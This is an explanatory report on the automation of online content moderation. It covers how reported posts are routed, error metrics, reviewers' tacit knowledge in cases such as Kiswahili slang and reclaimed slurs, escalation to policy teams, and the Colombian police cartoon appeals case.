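# Losing human trust and safety expertise as moderation becomes automated

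## Who moderates content, and which parts have been automated

Trust and safety is the name online companies give to the teams, rules and tools that protect their users from abuse, fraud and harmful content. The phrase comes from electronic commerce, where the auction site eBay used it in 1999 for a programme that offered escrow and support to strangers buying from one another. Social media companies later adopted it. Much of their trust and safety work is content moderation, which means deciding which posts and accounts break the platform's rules and what should happen to them.

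People and software have shared this work for more than a decade, and the software's share has grown. Since 2025 some platforms have also begun to give large language models, the technology behind chatbots, judgments that they used to leave to people. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) describes this as an emerging practice at Meta and other technology companies. (The Board is a body that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up to review its moderation decisions.)

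### The route of a reported post

Suppose someone reports a Facebook comment for containing a word long used as a racial slur. Meta has published a fairly detailed account of what happens next, and other large platforms work in broadly similar ways.

Meta's software checks posts as they go up, so the reported comment has already passed one check. Meta says it removes most violating content before anyone reports it. The report prompts another check, which may not involve a person. If the software can analyse the comment, it takes the comment down or leaves it up, and the case ends. Otherwise the comment joins a queue for a human reviewer, who decides whether posts and accounts break the rules.

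Meta orders its review queue by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Its reviewers once spent most of their day on user reports. Meta changed this because too many of the reported posts were trivial or plainly allowed, and because many of the reviewers' decisions on them did little to improve the software. A mild insult that few people have read can now wait behind a video that thousands are sharing but nobody has reported.

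Our comment eventually reaches a reviewer who knows the language and the subject. The reviewer works from enforcement guidance, the detailed internal instructions for applying a public rule. The tools described in Meta's *Training review teams* help with regional highlighting of slurs and pop-up definitions of certain words. The reviewer must still judge how a word is used because, as Meta's *How review teams work* points out, one person may use a slur as hate speech and another as self-empowerment. If the reviewer decides that the comment is an attack, he or she removes it and marks which policy it broke. If the guidance does not clearly settle the matter, the comment is an edge case, and the reviewer can escalate it to specialists on the company's operations or policy teams.

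Quality staff later decide a sample of finished cases again to see how often they reach the same decision. Platforms also check automated decisions. According to Social Media Today, TikTok said such checks confirmed 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025.

The comment's author can appeal. Human reviewers have largely handled appeals, and their decisions are a valuable record. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarizes Financial Times reporting, says that Meta trained its newer models partly on these past decisions. A small number of disputes go on to the Oversight Board. The final step inside the company is the policy team, which writes the public rules and the enforcement guidance, and can revise the guidance when the same kind of comment keeps coming up.

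### Who does the work

Contracted reviewers are the largest group of content moderators. In early 2022, outside companies employed more than 15,000 people to review content for Meta in more than 50 languages, at over 20 sites. One such employer is the consulting firm Accenture (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). Meta and TikTok have since moved to rely on fewer reviewers.

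In-house specialists are fewer than contractors and have broader jobs. Meta's include lawyers and people with a background in child safety, hate speech or counterterrorism, and they review posts as one of several duties. They handle the cases that contractors escalate. Policy writers work close to them in the organisation but spend their time wording the rules.

Investigators start from a pattern of behaviour, often across many accounts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes an Iranian influence operation that ran invented personas, some of them fake political scientists, and a second tier of accounts to amplify their posts. A reviewer who saw only one of those posts might have found nothing wrong with it. In 2025 Meta also removed 10.9 million accounts that it tied to scam centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

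Engineers and data scientists build the detection software and the queues. They depend on the other groups for examples. Meta's *Detecting violations* describes engineers, data scientists and review teams updating the technology together.

On services such as Reddit, volunteer moderators run their own communities and enforce both the platform's general rules and local rules they add. Replacing a company's contractors with software does not by itself replace these volunteers, though the same software is becoming available to them.

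### From word lists to language models

Keyword rules, the simplest tool, block or flag any post that contains a listed term, so people don't have to search for it. The rules can't tell an attack from a quotation or a joke. Decisions about a single word can affect many posts. According to *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025), Meta told the Oversight Board that the most moderated word on its platforms was the Arabic "shaheed", which has several meanings.

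Automated matching against known images and videos came into wide use in the late 2000s. The software computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each file and compares it with the hashes of files that someone has already identified. YouTube announced such a system for copyrighted material in 2007. In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which finds copies of known child sexual abuse images even when the copies are not quite identical. With these systems, people no longer had to judge the same file repeatedly, but someone still had to judge it the first time.

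Classifiers, which are models that engineers train on labelled examples to score how likely a new post is to break a given rule, took over much more of the work. Kayyali traces their rapid spread to June 2017, when Google announced classifiers for terrorist and violent extremist videos. The platform chooses the scores at which it acts. With hate speech, it might send a post with a fairly high score to a reviewer and automatically remove only one with a very high score. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes using AI both to find violations before users reported them and to decide cases in which a violation was highly likely. Classifiers took over most of the searching and most of the easy decisions, while people still reviewed the posts that scored in the middle of the range.

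The platform can shift that middle range without changing the model, by changing how much confidence it requires. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company would require much higher confidence before its filters took content down.

A classifier is trained on labelled examples, never on the text of the policy itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that training finds whatever distinguishes the examples people labelled unsafe from those they labelled safe, and the rule is only implicit in that difference. Changing the policy therefore means retraining the classifier, usually with new labels. With this generation of tools, a written rule reached the software only through reviewers' decisions.

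Language-model reviewers remove that dependence, at least in principle. The operator gives a large language model the policy and the post, and the model returns a decision, often with reasons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which developers can download and run themselves, works this way with whatever policy they supply. Meta said in January 2025 that it had begun to use language models for a second opinion on some content before taking action, and its later plans go much further. Language models could now take over the work that classifiers had left to people, which is reading an unclear post in context and deciding whether the policy applies to it.

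Meta (2026) reports that in early tests its newer systems caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It says the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. With automation, a rule change can also take effect as soon as someone edits the written policy. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) notes that writing policy and implementing it technically used to be separate jobs, often with little collaboration, but the same document now serves both, so staff need both kinds of skill.

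But Neumann, Turk and colleagues argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) that a policy in the prompt does not fully determine what the model does. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes how minor changes in a policy's wording or layout can flip the decision on the same post. Someone then has to notice the flip and know which decision was right.

Older tools also remain in use, and a big platform runs several generations of tools at once. OpenAI acknowledged in its October 2025 *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still outperform its policy-reading model, and that the model could need a lot of time and computing power. Models have improved since then, but there is still little reason to run a large model on an image whose fingerprint is already on a list.

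### Precision, recall and prevalence

Platforms use a few standard measures to describe how well moderation works, and these are easy to misread. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 posts, 1,000 break the rules. The platform removes 800 posts, 80 of them by mistake.

| | Breaks the rules | Follows the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Left up | 280 | 98,920 | 99,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

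Precision is the share of enforced items that broke the rules, here 720 out of 800, or 90%. Recall is the share of all rule-breaking items that the system found, here 720 out of 1,000, or 72%. Prevalence is the share of views that went to rule-breaking posts. If the 100,000 posts drew a million views, and 1,500 of those were of rule-breaking posts, prevalence is 0.15%.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is 99.64% in this example. This high figure means very little, because a platform that removed nothing would score 99%.

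Publicly reported error rates depend heavily on the denominator. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven on Facebook was wrong. Meta had earlier said that it removed less than 0.1% of all content incorrectly. These statements are compatible because the first measures errors as a share of enforcement actions and the second as a share of all content. In the table, 80 mistaken removals are 10% of removals and 0.08% of posts.

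Prevalence figures are estimated from samples that people label, so a change in labelling can change the result. Meta's estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views in late 2025. The company attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changed review workflows, which affected how people labelled the sample.

Recall is harder still to measure, since it requires an estimate of what the system missed. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to publish accuracy indicators. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the results from eight of them for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% and a recall of 52%. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15%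 for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements, which is hard to explain unless it calculated the two differently. TikTok reported a recall of 93.8%, the same figure it gave for the share of violating content on which its automated systems had acted without human review. The match suggests that TikTok entered that share in the field for recall. If so, the figure leaves out every violation that nobody found.

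### Automated removals and automated reviews

TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the European Union in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, Social Media Today reports. According to heise online, the Financial Times reported in 2026 that language models had replaced half of all human review requests at Meta. The two figures are not directly comparable, because TikTok's is a share of removals and Meta's is a share of review requests.

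Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 940 of them by software alone. Reviewers look at 500 other posts that the software was uncertain about, remove 60 and leave 440 up. The platform can truthfully say that 94% of its removals are automated. If it then gives half of the 500 reviews to a language model and the outcomes stay the same, the automated share of removals rises to about 97%, while the number of human judgments falls by half.

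A platform can automate a large share of its removals and still have a large, busy review staff. The rate of automated removal also provides almost no information about how difficult cases are handled. Removal counts exclude decisions to leave a post up, some of which take the most thought. The second kind of automation is the one that reduces expertise, and the usual statistics barely measure it.

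An outsider also cannot easily recover the missing number from official records. The European database of moderation decisions records automated detection separately from automated decisions, which is useful in principle because a person may decide a case that software found, or the other way around. But Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok recorded 91% of its actions as fully automated, while X marked nearly all of its actions as non-automated even though it had acted almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their summary reports but classified no individual decision in the database as fully automated.

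### What else reviewing produces

Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, last updated in 2022, says that reviewers train the company's software with each decision, and that the policy label they attach helps the software get better at detecting harmful content. It adds that reviewers tend to decide better than technology when a case is ambiguous. Meta's newer systems still draw on reviewers' work. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before letting the model enforce anything.

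Four tasks draw on knowledge gained from reviewing content. Policy writers need to know where a rule fails. Training a classifier requires labeled examples, and testing a classifier or language model requires reference labels, the decisions that count as correct. Someone also has to notice new kinds of abuse before a rule or label exists for them.

Meta says its experts will continue to write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and make the highest-risk decisions. That may be enough, but it assumes that the experts can keep their knowledge current, and that the company can find successors for them, when far fewer people spend their days looking at posts. The case for or against automation here depends on what happens to those four tasks when most of the reviewing stops, which a count of removals doesn't measure.

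## What experienced reviewers know that written rules leave out

A platform that lets its reviewers go keeps its enforcement guidance but loses whatever they knew beyond it, except what survives in their past decisions. Much of that knowledge is tacit judgment, a skill that a person can use reliably but cannot fully write down as rules.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

*The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) bases its account of tacit knowledge on everyday abilities. We can recognize a familiar face among a million others, yet we usually can't explain how. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out the shapes in an X-ray of a lung. They have to learn this through practice because their teachers can't fully put the skill into words.

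His explanation distinguishes two kinds of awareness. Focal awareness is attention to the thing itself, such as a face. Subsidiary awareness is our reliance on clues, such as the shape of the eyes, while we attend to the face. We can use the clues only while we aren't focusing on them. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers, for example, can become unable to play. An expert who tries to list the clues is therefore doing something different from using them, and the list will probably be incomplete.

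A correct rule isn't enough to teach a beginner a skill. To recover from a lean, a cyclist must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α is the angle of the lean. Nobody learns to ride from this formula. A driving manual is more useful, but only once the learner has connected its words to real pedals and roads. Polanyi concluded that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable", because people need unwritten skill to understand and apply even a written rule.

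Better guidance can therefore reduce, but never eliminate, what a reviewer has to know beyond it. A reviewer who has memorised the rule on slurs must still see that a particular comment is an attack. This argument doesn't establish that reviewers' tacit judgments are correct, or that only people can have them. Polanyi himself cites an experiment in which people saw nonsense syllables and received an electric shock after some of them. They soon showed signs of expecting the shock after those syllables, but couldn't identify them when asked. Classifiers learn from labelled examples in a similar way, so software may still acquire some knowledge from reviewers' decisions that is hard to put into a policy.

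### What reviewers notice

Much of reviewers' skill is linguistic. For *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media*, Elswah (2024) interviewed 23 content moderators, creators and digital rights advocates in Kenya and Tanzania. The word "shoga" can mean "friend" in Tanzania but more likely means "gay" in Kenya, so a friendly greeting in one country can look like a remark about someone's sexuality in the other. Young people in Nairobi also speak Sheng, a variety of Kiswahili that keeps taking in new words from songs, memes and political events. A list of its insults would soon be out of date, and users also invent coded language to get past filters.

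The same word can also have several uses within a single language. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) uses 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the affected communities labelled the posts by context, with options including sarcasm, quotation, recollection and counter-speech. Someone who writes a slur to mock bigots uses the same word as a bigot, so to tell them apart, a reviewer needs to work out who is speaking to whom and how those people normally talk to each other.

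Reviewers have described this kind of reasoning in interviews. Sarah T. Roberts's book *Behind the Screen* (2019), an early account of paid moderators, described skills such as knowing a culture and quickly recognising symbols and hidden meanings. In autumn 2020, Roberts, Wood and Eadon interviewed 19 trust and safety staff at a mid-sized American platform they called FanBase, and reported the findings in *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything* (2023). One team lead began by asking whether a report concerned a user, a message, an image or a whole chat room, because the answer determined what evidence to look for. An analyst said that gore takes less than two seconds to recognise. Reports of extremism take much longer, partly because reviewers weigh users' privacy against the chance that a room contains dangerous hate speech. A member of the policy team thought that FanBase's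 chat rooms made relationships between users easier to understand than they would be on Twitter.

The FanBase team was especially alert to signs of real danger. A few years earlier, far-right extremists had planned a violent white supremacist event in the company's chat rooms, and the company had set up an anti-extremism team in response. Remembering this made staff more willing to act, and one specialist said they would rather be slightly too strict than risk someone dying. Some users complained that the team moderated too quickly, but interviews alone can't show whether they were right. Experience had changed how much risk the reviewers would accept, but it hadn't necessarily made them more accurate.

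Moderators do more than enforce rules. Minna Ruckenstein and Linda Turunen (2020) used the phrase "logic of care" for moderators' continuing effort to maintain a platform's culture, including by dealing with problems that break no rule. King's College London's *Uncovering the highly skilled emotional work of content moderators* (2025) describes something similar at Care Opinion, a British non-profit site where people review health services. Its moderators manage their own distress while staying engaged enough to protect vulnerable users. The site has a strong ethos of social service, and moderators at a commercial contractor may have much less scope to work this way.

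An experienced reviewer may also notice that a rule gives the wrong result. FanBase's head of policy wanted staff to think like federal judges, who decide the case in front of them but can also strike down a bad law. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) gives an example from Tamil speakers, who said that platforms left up caste-based harassment even though they removed similar abuse on other grounds. The platforms had based their policies on American conditions and had not listed caste as a protected characteristic. A reviewer who applied that list correctly would leave the harassment up, and only someone who understood caste would notice the omission.

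### One edge case: the ochre dance

A Kenyan reviewer described to Elswah how a rule against nudity works in practice. Under the general rule alone, a video of women dancing with their breasts uncovered should come down, but the platform makes an exception for culturally appropriate content.

The reviewer notices that the women have red ochre on their skin and are dancing at a community's cultural festival, so the exception applies and the video stays up. The written policy allows for this result, but it doesn't explain how to recognise the festival. A reviewer who had never heard of such festivals might see only nudity. Reviewers would need the same knowledge to spot someone using red paint as an excuse for a sexual video.

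Another Kenyan reviewer gave an example that needs less judgment. TikTok's reviewers had to tag khat, a leaf people chew as a stimulant, as a drug in videos from Tanzania but not in videos from Kenya, where it is a cash crop. Someone had to know about this difference before the company could write the rule. After that, a reviewer only had to identify the leaf and check the country, and software could plausibly do both. Knowledge of the dance, by contrast, fits only partly into a rule.

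### Reasons to doubt reviewers' judgment

Platforms try to turn as much as they can into precise rules like the one on khat, with good reason. When thousands of people apply a vague rule, users get different answers depending on who reads their posts. But the attempt at precision can become absurdly literal. A reviewer of Arabic videos for TikTok told Elswah and colleagues about instructions to measure how many centimetres of cleavage were visible. TikTok's reviewers would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but leave it up if it came from Tunisia.

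Local discretion can also harm users. Elswah and colleagues, who spent 18 months studying moderation in four languages, warn that rules adapted to local norms can suppress posts about women's rights or LGBTQ issues. Reviewers found one worldwide policy easier to understand. Those who worked with regional versions often forgot which interpretation applied to which region, and many still couldn't remember during the interviews.

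Most reviewers also have very little time. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 content moderators in India for *To let content be or not be*. According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), they routinely received around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, which leaves about 19 seconds for each. FanBase expected its established staff to handle 500 reports a week, or nearly five minutes per report in a 40-hour week. It also employed its reviewers directly and paid them an average of $90,000 a year. FanBase's long discussions may therefore be a poor guide to what contractors do.

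Quick decisions can still take skill. People recognise faces at once, and Polanyi used this as one of his main examples of tacit knowledge. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without*, which draws on 38 interviews in India, describes decisions that take only a few seconds but require close knowledge of the manuals.

*Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025) offers more damaging evidence, which Chatterjee's team gathered over shared screens. One reviewer removed every word that the software had highlighted in yellow from a profile, as her supervisor wanted, without considering the context. Another skipped items whose visibility needed reducing, because that took four steps, while removing a post took two. Over time, reviewers condensed long guidelines into a short list of dos and don'ts. The software often showed a post without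 the conversation around it, which left reviewers little context for judging it. In queues like these, people were already working much like keyword filters. A language model given the whole conversation might apply more judgment than they could.

Many reviewers also lack the local knowledge that makes human review valuable. Contractors in Nairobi hired almost exclusively Kenyans to review Kiswahili from across East Africa. One former reviewer told Elswah that when a Tanzanian post was unclear, the reviewer would ask the quality analyst, who was also Kenyan, and the analyst would say to decide anyway and discuss it later in training. If the guess was wrong, the reviewer lost points. Elsewhere, Tunisians reviewed posts from the Gulf, and reviewers in South Asia worked from machine translations of Tamil into English without knowing what the original language was. Reviewers of Quechua, a group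 of indigenous languages of the Andes, used a policy translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua, which listed offensive terms that meant nothing to Quechua speakers.

Not everyone accepts that such mismatches do much harm. During a year at the Oxford Internet Institute, Sabrina Ahmad interviewed Indian moderators, their executives and American policy specialists. *Don't Blame Your Indian Content Moderator* argues that training teaches reviewers about the cultures of their Western clients and that accusations of cultural bias are largely unsupported. Both accounts could be true. A client can teach the conventions it knows well, but a Nairobi contractor without Tanzanian staff has nobody to teach Tanzanian usage. The former reviewer in Kenya said the team came to understand Tanzanian Swahili over time. If so, even reviewers who started with the wrong background gained knowledge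 that a company would lose by replacing them.

### How often reviewers disagree

Interviews show that reviewers disagree but give little idea of how often. The most precise number in the Indian research is the platforms' target of at least 95% accuracy, which would allow up to 75 wrong decisions per person per day at 1,500 items a shift. Meta measures the error rate of its enforcement, but the figure covers decisions by software as well as by people.

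Agreement between reviewers doesn't prove accuracy either. A Kenyan reviewer and a Kenyan quality analyst may agree about a Tanzanian post because both have misunderstood it. People with local knowledge can also disagree. In the collection that Chance and Chang used, at least five members of the relevant community labelled each post, and its creators published every label without declaring one answer correct. Chance and Chang had to combine the labels to score a model, which hid some of the disagreement.

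### How much language models reproduce

Language models can already make many of the easier distinctions. Wen, Crowe and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sensitive Topics*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o separated messages about sensitive mental health topics from ordinary ones with 99.5% accuracy. The ordinary messages came from everyday chats labelled "happy" and the sensitive ones from counselling platforms, so few messages were likely to be borderline.

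The same paper describes an earlier test of GPT-3.5 on 744 Reddit posts from nine communities. That model cleared 92.3% of the posts that followed the rules but caught only 43.1% of those that broke them. It did well when a keyword revealed the violation but missed more complicated cases. Both models are now old, but the contrast between the two tests still shows how much a score depends on whether judging the posts requires context.

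Later, *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) tested specialised moderation models from OpenAI, Meta and Google on material from ten human-labelled datasets covering subjects such as hate speech, sexism and stereotypes. It found weaknesses and recommended keeping people involved.

Chance and Chang come closest to testing tacit judgment directly. They tested whether four general-purpose language models and four systems built for moderation could tell if each slur in 300 posts was derogatory or reclaimed, meaning that a member of the group was using it with pride or affection. None reliably agreed with the community's judgment, and the moderation systems had no clear advantage over the general-purpose models. All eight did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed.

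The researchers then added explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. This changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. Polanyi might have expected this, since a definition of reclamation is little help to someone who can't recognize it in a sentence. The result also weakens the hope that a platform can correct such mistakes just by explaining its policy more fully.

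This audit has important limits. The general-purpose models included GPT-4o and small versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, all from 2024, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. Two of the moderation systems could only flag a post as harmful, so the researchers counted any flag as a judgment that the slur was derogatory, even though something else in the post might have triggered it. The community members also answered on the assumption that the author belonged to the group, which a reviewer on a real platform often has to work out and may not be able to.

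Comparisons across languages are harder to find, and much of the evidence comes from people who build language tools. In a discussion with Elswah, ten researchers who work on Kiswahili software said that Sheng, local dialects and mixing languages in one sentence made it hard to collect data and build models that work across East Africa. Some had used ChatGPT to label their training examples because human labelling was expensive. If ChatGPT mislabelled a Sheng insult, the new model could learn the same mistake.

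Models have improved since that discussion in 2024, and Meta says its newer systems cover many languages and do better than its review teams on sexual solicitation. But a system that covers Kiswahili can still misread "shoga", and one that does well on solicitation may not handle satire or reclaimed slurs well.

### Cases that nobody has decided

All these tests score a model against decisions that people have already made. A model can score well overall and still fail on the decisions that need the most judgment. If 950 of 1,000 past cases were routine and 50 were hard, a model that got every routine case and half of the hard ones right would score 97.5%. *Inside content moderation* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, notes that the cases left to human moderators are often the most complex and distressing. Platforms have now begun to hand those cases to language models.

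When a situation is new, reviewers don't even have a past decision to match. FanBase's staff faced this problem after the 2020 American election, when false claims spread under the slogan "Stop the Steal". They debated whether to punish the people who repeated the claims or the chat rooms that allowed them. One analyst pointed out that nearly everyone on the team leaned left, and worried that they were being too lenient with right-wing rooms to avoid looking biased. They also had to consider the company's image. The discussion lasted an hour or two and reached no real conclusion, though the analyst thought they had ended up warning some individual users. Roberts and colleagues regard the discussion as a first attempt at a company-wide policy on misinformation.

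A language model could have given an answer in seconds, and perhaps a better one. But nobody could have checked that answer against a correct decision, because the company had not yet decided what it wanted to allow.

Neumann and colleagues go further, arguing that AI can only look backward, because it learns from past language, so new situations need people. This goes too far as a claim about ability. Reviewers also learn from past cases, and a language model can apply a rule's purpose to a case the rule's writers never considered. Given the reasons for banning harassment over race or religion, a model might well identify harassment over caste as similar.

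They argue more convincingly that a model cannot be accountable for its decisions and should therefore only help people make them. Adding caste to the list would change what millions of people in India and Sri Lanka may say to one another, and users who objected would need someone at the company who could explain the decision and reverse it. That person would also need to know enough about caste to judge the objection.

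## How hard cases reach policy writers and return as rules

A reviewer who notices that a rule gives the wrong result usually can't change the rule. Someone with more authority has to hear about the problem and see that it affects more than one odd post. Platforms escalate a case to specialists mainly to get that case right, but the policy team can also learn from escalated cases where the rules need work.

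### From one reviewer's doubt to a new rule

Klonick (2018), in *The New Governors*, pieced together how this worked at Facebook from interviews with reviewers and policy staff and from leaked guidance, which was an outsourcing company's version of Facebook's rules. The details are now out of date, though Meta says its reviewers still pass unclear cases to specialists.

Facebook had three tiers of moderators. Tier 3 did most of the daily reviewing, typically from call centres in countries such as India, the Philippines and Ireland. Tier 2 supervised Tier 3 and took urgent or difficult cases. Tier 1 was mostly lawyers and policy staff at headquarters.

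A Tier 3 reviewer could remove a post, leave it up or escalate it. Doubt was one reason to escalate, but the guidance also required reviewers to escalate certain subjects even when they were sure, including self-harm, Holocaust denial, maps of Kurdistan and credible threats. One sign of a credible threat was the presence of three of four details: a time, a place, a method and a specific target. A threat to stab a named person at a party therefore went up to Tier 2, while a threat to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve did not.

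Facebook could also find hard cases that no reviewer had doubted. It often gave the same post to several Tier 3 reviewers, and when they disagreed, a Tier 2 moderator decided. Reviewers can each feel certain and still give opposite answers, which is a good sign that the rule is unclear.

Someone then has to notice a pattern. Around 2010, Facebook gave a new team in India a list of features that made a picture too sexual. The list ended with an instruction to remove anything else that felt sexual or pornographic. Within a day or two, according to the former policy manager Jud Hoffman, wrong decisions jumped because the team was removing pictures of open-mouth kissing. Any one of those removals could have looked like an individual mistake, but together they showed that people in India and California differed on what felt sexual. Guidance that leaked in 2012 explicitly allowed kissing, though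 this episode may or may not have been the reason.

The policy team must then agree on a change. Vice described Facebook's team, when the company had about 7,500 reviewers, as a mix of lawyers, public relations professionals, former public policy specialists and crisis managers. A former team member told the House January 6 Committee, which investigated the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, that much of the job was bringing operations, engineering and legal staff together with the policy team to understand a problem before writing a rule.

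Facebook's *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* (2018) gives three reasons for changing a rule: advice from outside the company, shifts in how people use language, and gaps in the existing policy. Reviewers are well placed to notice the last two. But they compete for policy writers' attention with governments, journalists and campaign groups, and Klonick found that all three groups had influenced the rules.

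The internal guidance changed much more often than the public rules. One leaked version listed seven changes, among them how to treat the flag of the PKK, a Kurdish militant group, as opposed to the flag of Kurdistan. That change seems to have started with someone who was unsure how to handle a particular picture.

Finally, the new rule has to reach everyone who applies it. Facebook introduced a policy on sexual language and solicitation with thirteen examples of what to remove or keep. Engineers must also retrain classifiers on new labels or edit a language model's instructions. Guidance can also get lost. In a 2021 case, the Oversight Board told Facebook to restore "misplaced" guidance that its policy team had written in 2017, and to inform all its moderators that it existed. Facebook agreed to restore the guidance and train its reviewers on it.

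### Why reviewers' warnings often went unheard

In *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), Lindsay Blackwell, who had worked at Facebook and Twitter, asked practitioners how well this process worked. She held six online workshops in June and July 2022 with 33 people from technology companies, universities and non-profits, nine of whom had been moderators. She chose participants for their expertise. In the industry, she first approached people she already knew, because talking to a researcher could put their jobs at risk.

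Each workshop had four to seven participants. They listed the obstacles to good moderation and picked their top three. Then they mapped the current moderation process in pairs, and redrew the maps as if practical limits didn't exist. Blackwell analysed the transcripts by theme.

Participants from the industry said that other employees had little access to reviewers' daily experience, so policies largely didn't reflect it. Yet reviewers had the most direct and up-to-date knowledge of what users were doing. A data scientist who had worked at Google and Facebook said that contractors were "partitioned off somewhere else", where the rest of the company couldn't see what they did.

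Part of the trouble came from how companies divided the work. The policy team decided what it considered harmful, and someone then turned this into steps that thousands of reviewers could follow. One participant called the difference between the two "the gap between policy and protocol". A reviewer who saw only the steps could follow them correctly without realising that they defeated the policy's purpose.

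Asking reviewers directly didn't always help. Sarah T. Roberts, a former staff researcher at Twitter, said that contractors' employees didn't seem free to speak during site visits, perhaps because of pressure from management. Their work was also so fragmented that they might not understand what the people designing their tools wanted to know. Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, said that working with the outsourcing sites was gruelling and counted for little in Facebook's performance reviews, so people often dropped it. High turnover also made it harder to build shared knowledge.

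Some people had a much easier route to policy writers. Mark Handel of Meta and Del Harvey, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, mapped the current process and included "random issues encountered by friends of the C-suite" (top executives) under "priority input". The Oversight Board has also worried about who gets heard. It recommended that Meta keep business considerations out of the escalation of posts that matter for human rights or the public interest, and Meta has published a reply.

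Blackwell's study didn't count how often reviewers' warnings failed to get through to policy staff. Most participants were Western, and few were outsourced reviewers. But at least 11 worked full-time for major technology companies, so much of the criticism came from inside the companies that should have been listening. At FanBase, reviewers and policy staff debated cases together, which suggests that the two groups don't have to be separated.

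The workshops also took place months before ChatGPT appeared, so language models didn't cause the weak feedback process at the largest platforms. A company that replaces reviewers whose warnings never reached the policy team loses less feedback than one might expect, but it also loses the chance to start listening to them.

### A mistake that 210 successful appeals did not correct

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes a case in which many people knew the right answer. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon version of the national police crest that showed three officers beating a person on the ground, with the words "Bolillo y Pata" ("baton and kick").

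Sixteen months later, Meta removed the cartoon. A reviewer had mistakenly added it to a bank of digital fingerprints for material from criminal organisations, and software was removing matching posts. Meta later admitted that the cartoon broke no rule.

An entry in such a bank is in effect a narrow rule that bans one picture wherever it appears. Meta told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before an image entered this type of bank, so either two people made the same mistake or the safeguard failed in some other way.

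Users appealed 215 of the removals, and reviewers sided with the user in 210 (98%) of those appeals. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the entry in place, so the software kept wrongly removing posts even after reviewers had repeatedly reversed its decisions.

The successful appeals did trigger an automatic alert to an engineering team, but the image was still in the bank when the Board raised the case a month later. The Board couldn't establish whether the engineers had told the people whose job was to decide if the cartoon broke the rules.

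The user who went to the Board was evidently one of the five whose appeals had failed. Meta had rejected that appeal on a new ground, incitement to violence. The other 210 had got their posts back and had little reason to go further, so Meta corrected the entry only because it had also wrongly rejected an appeal.

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes several ways to correct mistakes. Alerts about unusual numbers of appeals go to operations teams, which can remove an entry and add a harmless image to an "ignore" bank so that the software doesn't catch it again. Meta also expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses action against an image until someone reviews it again. The pause begins after a small number of successful appeals, if they make up a reasonable share of the total. For some established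 banks, staff remove heavily appealed items within 48 hours.

A circuit breaker makes good use of automation because it combines the decisions of reviewers who may never speak to one another, but someone still has to act on the result. Meta said that no single team ran all its banks, so changes would be gradual and time limits would vary. It declined to publish error rates for each policy's banks, saying they could mislead without context, so outsiders have no good way to check whether the repairs have worked.

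### Moderators who repair their own rules

On Reddit, the volunteer moderators who read a community's posts can also change many of its rules. They configure a program called AutoModerator, for example to remove or report every comment that contains a certain word. To study it, Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 other moderators (*Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation*, 2019). Shagun Jhaver already moderated several communities and wondered whether software could save him time and spare him some of the psychological strain, according to MIT Technology Review's *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019).

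If a moderator sets AutoModerator to remove every comment containing "idiot", it will also remove "I felt like an idiot when I found my keys". The commenter's complaint goes to the person who wrote the rule or to a fellow moderator, who can change the rule that evening without persuading another department that the problem exists.

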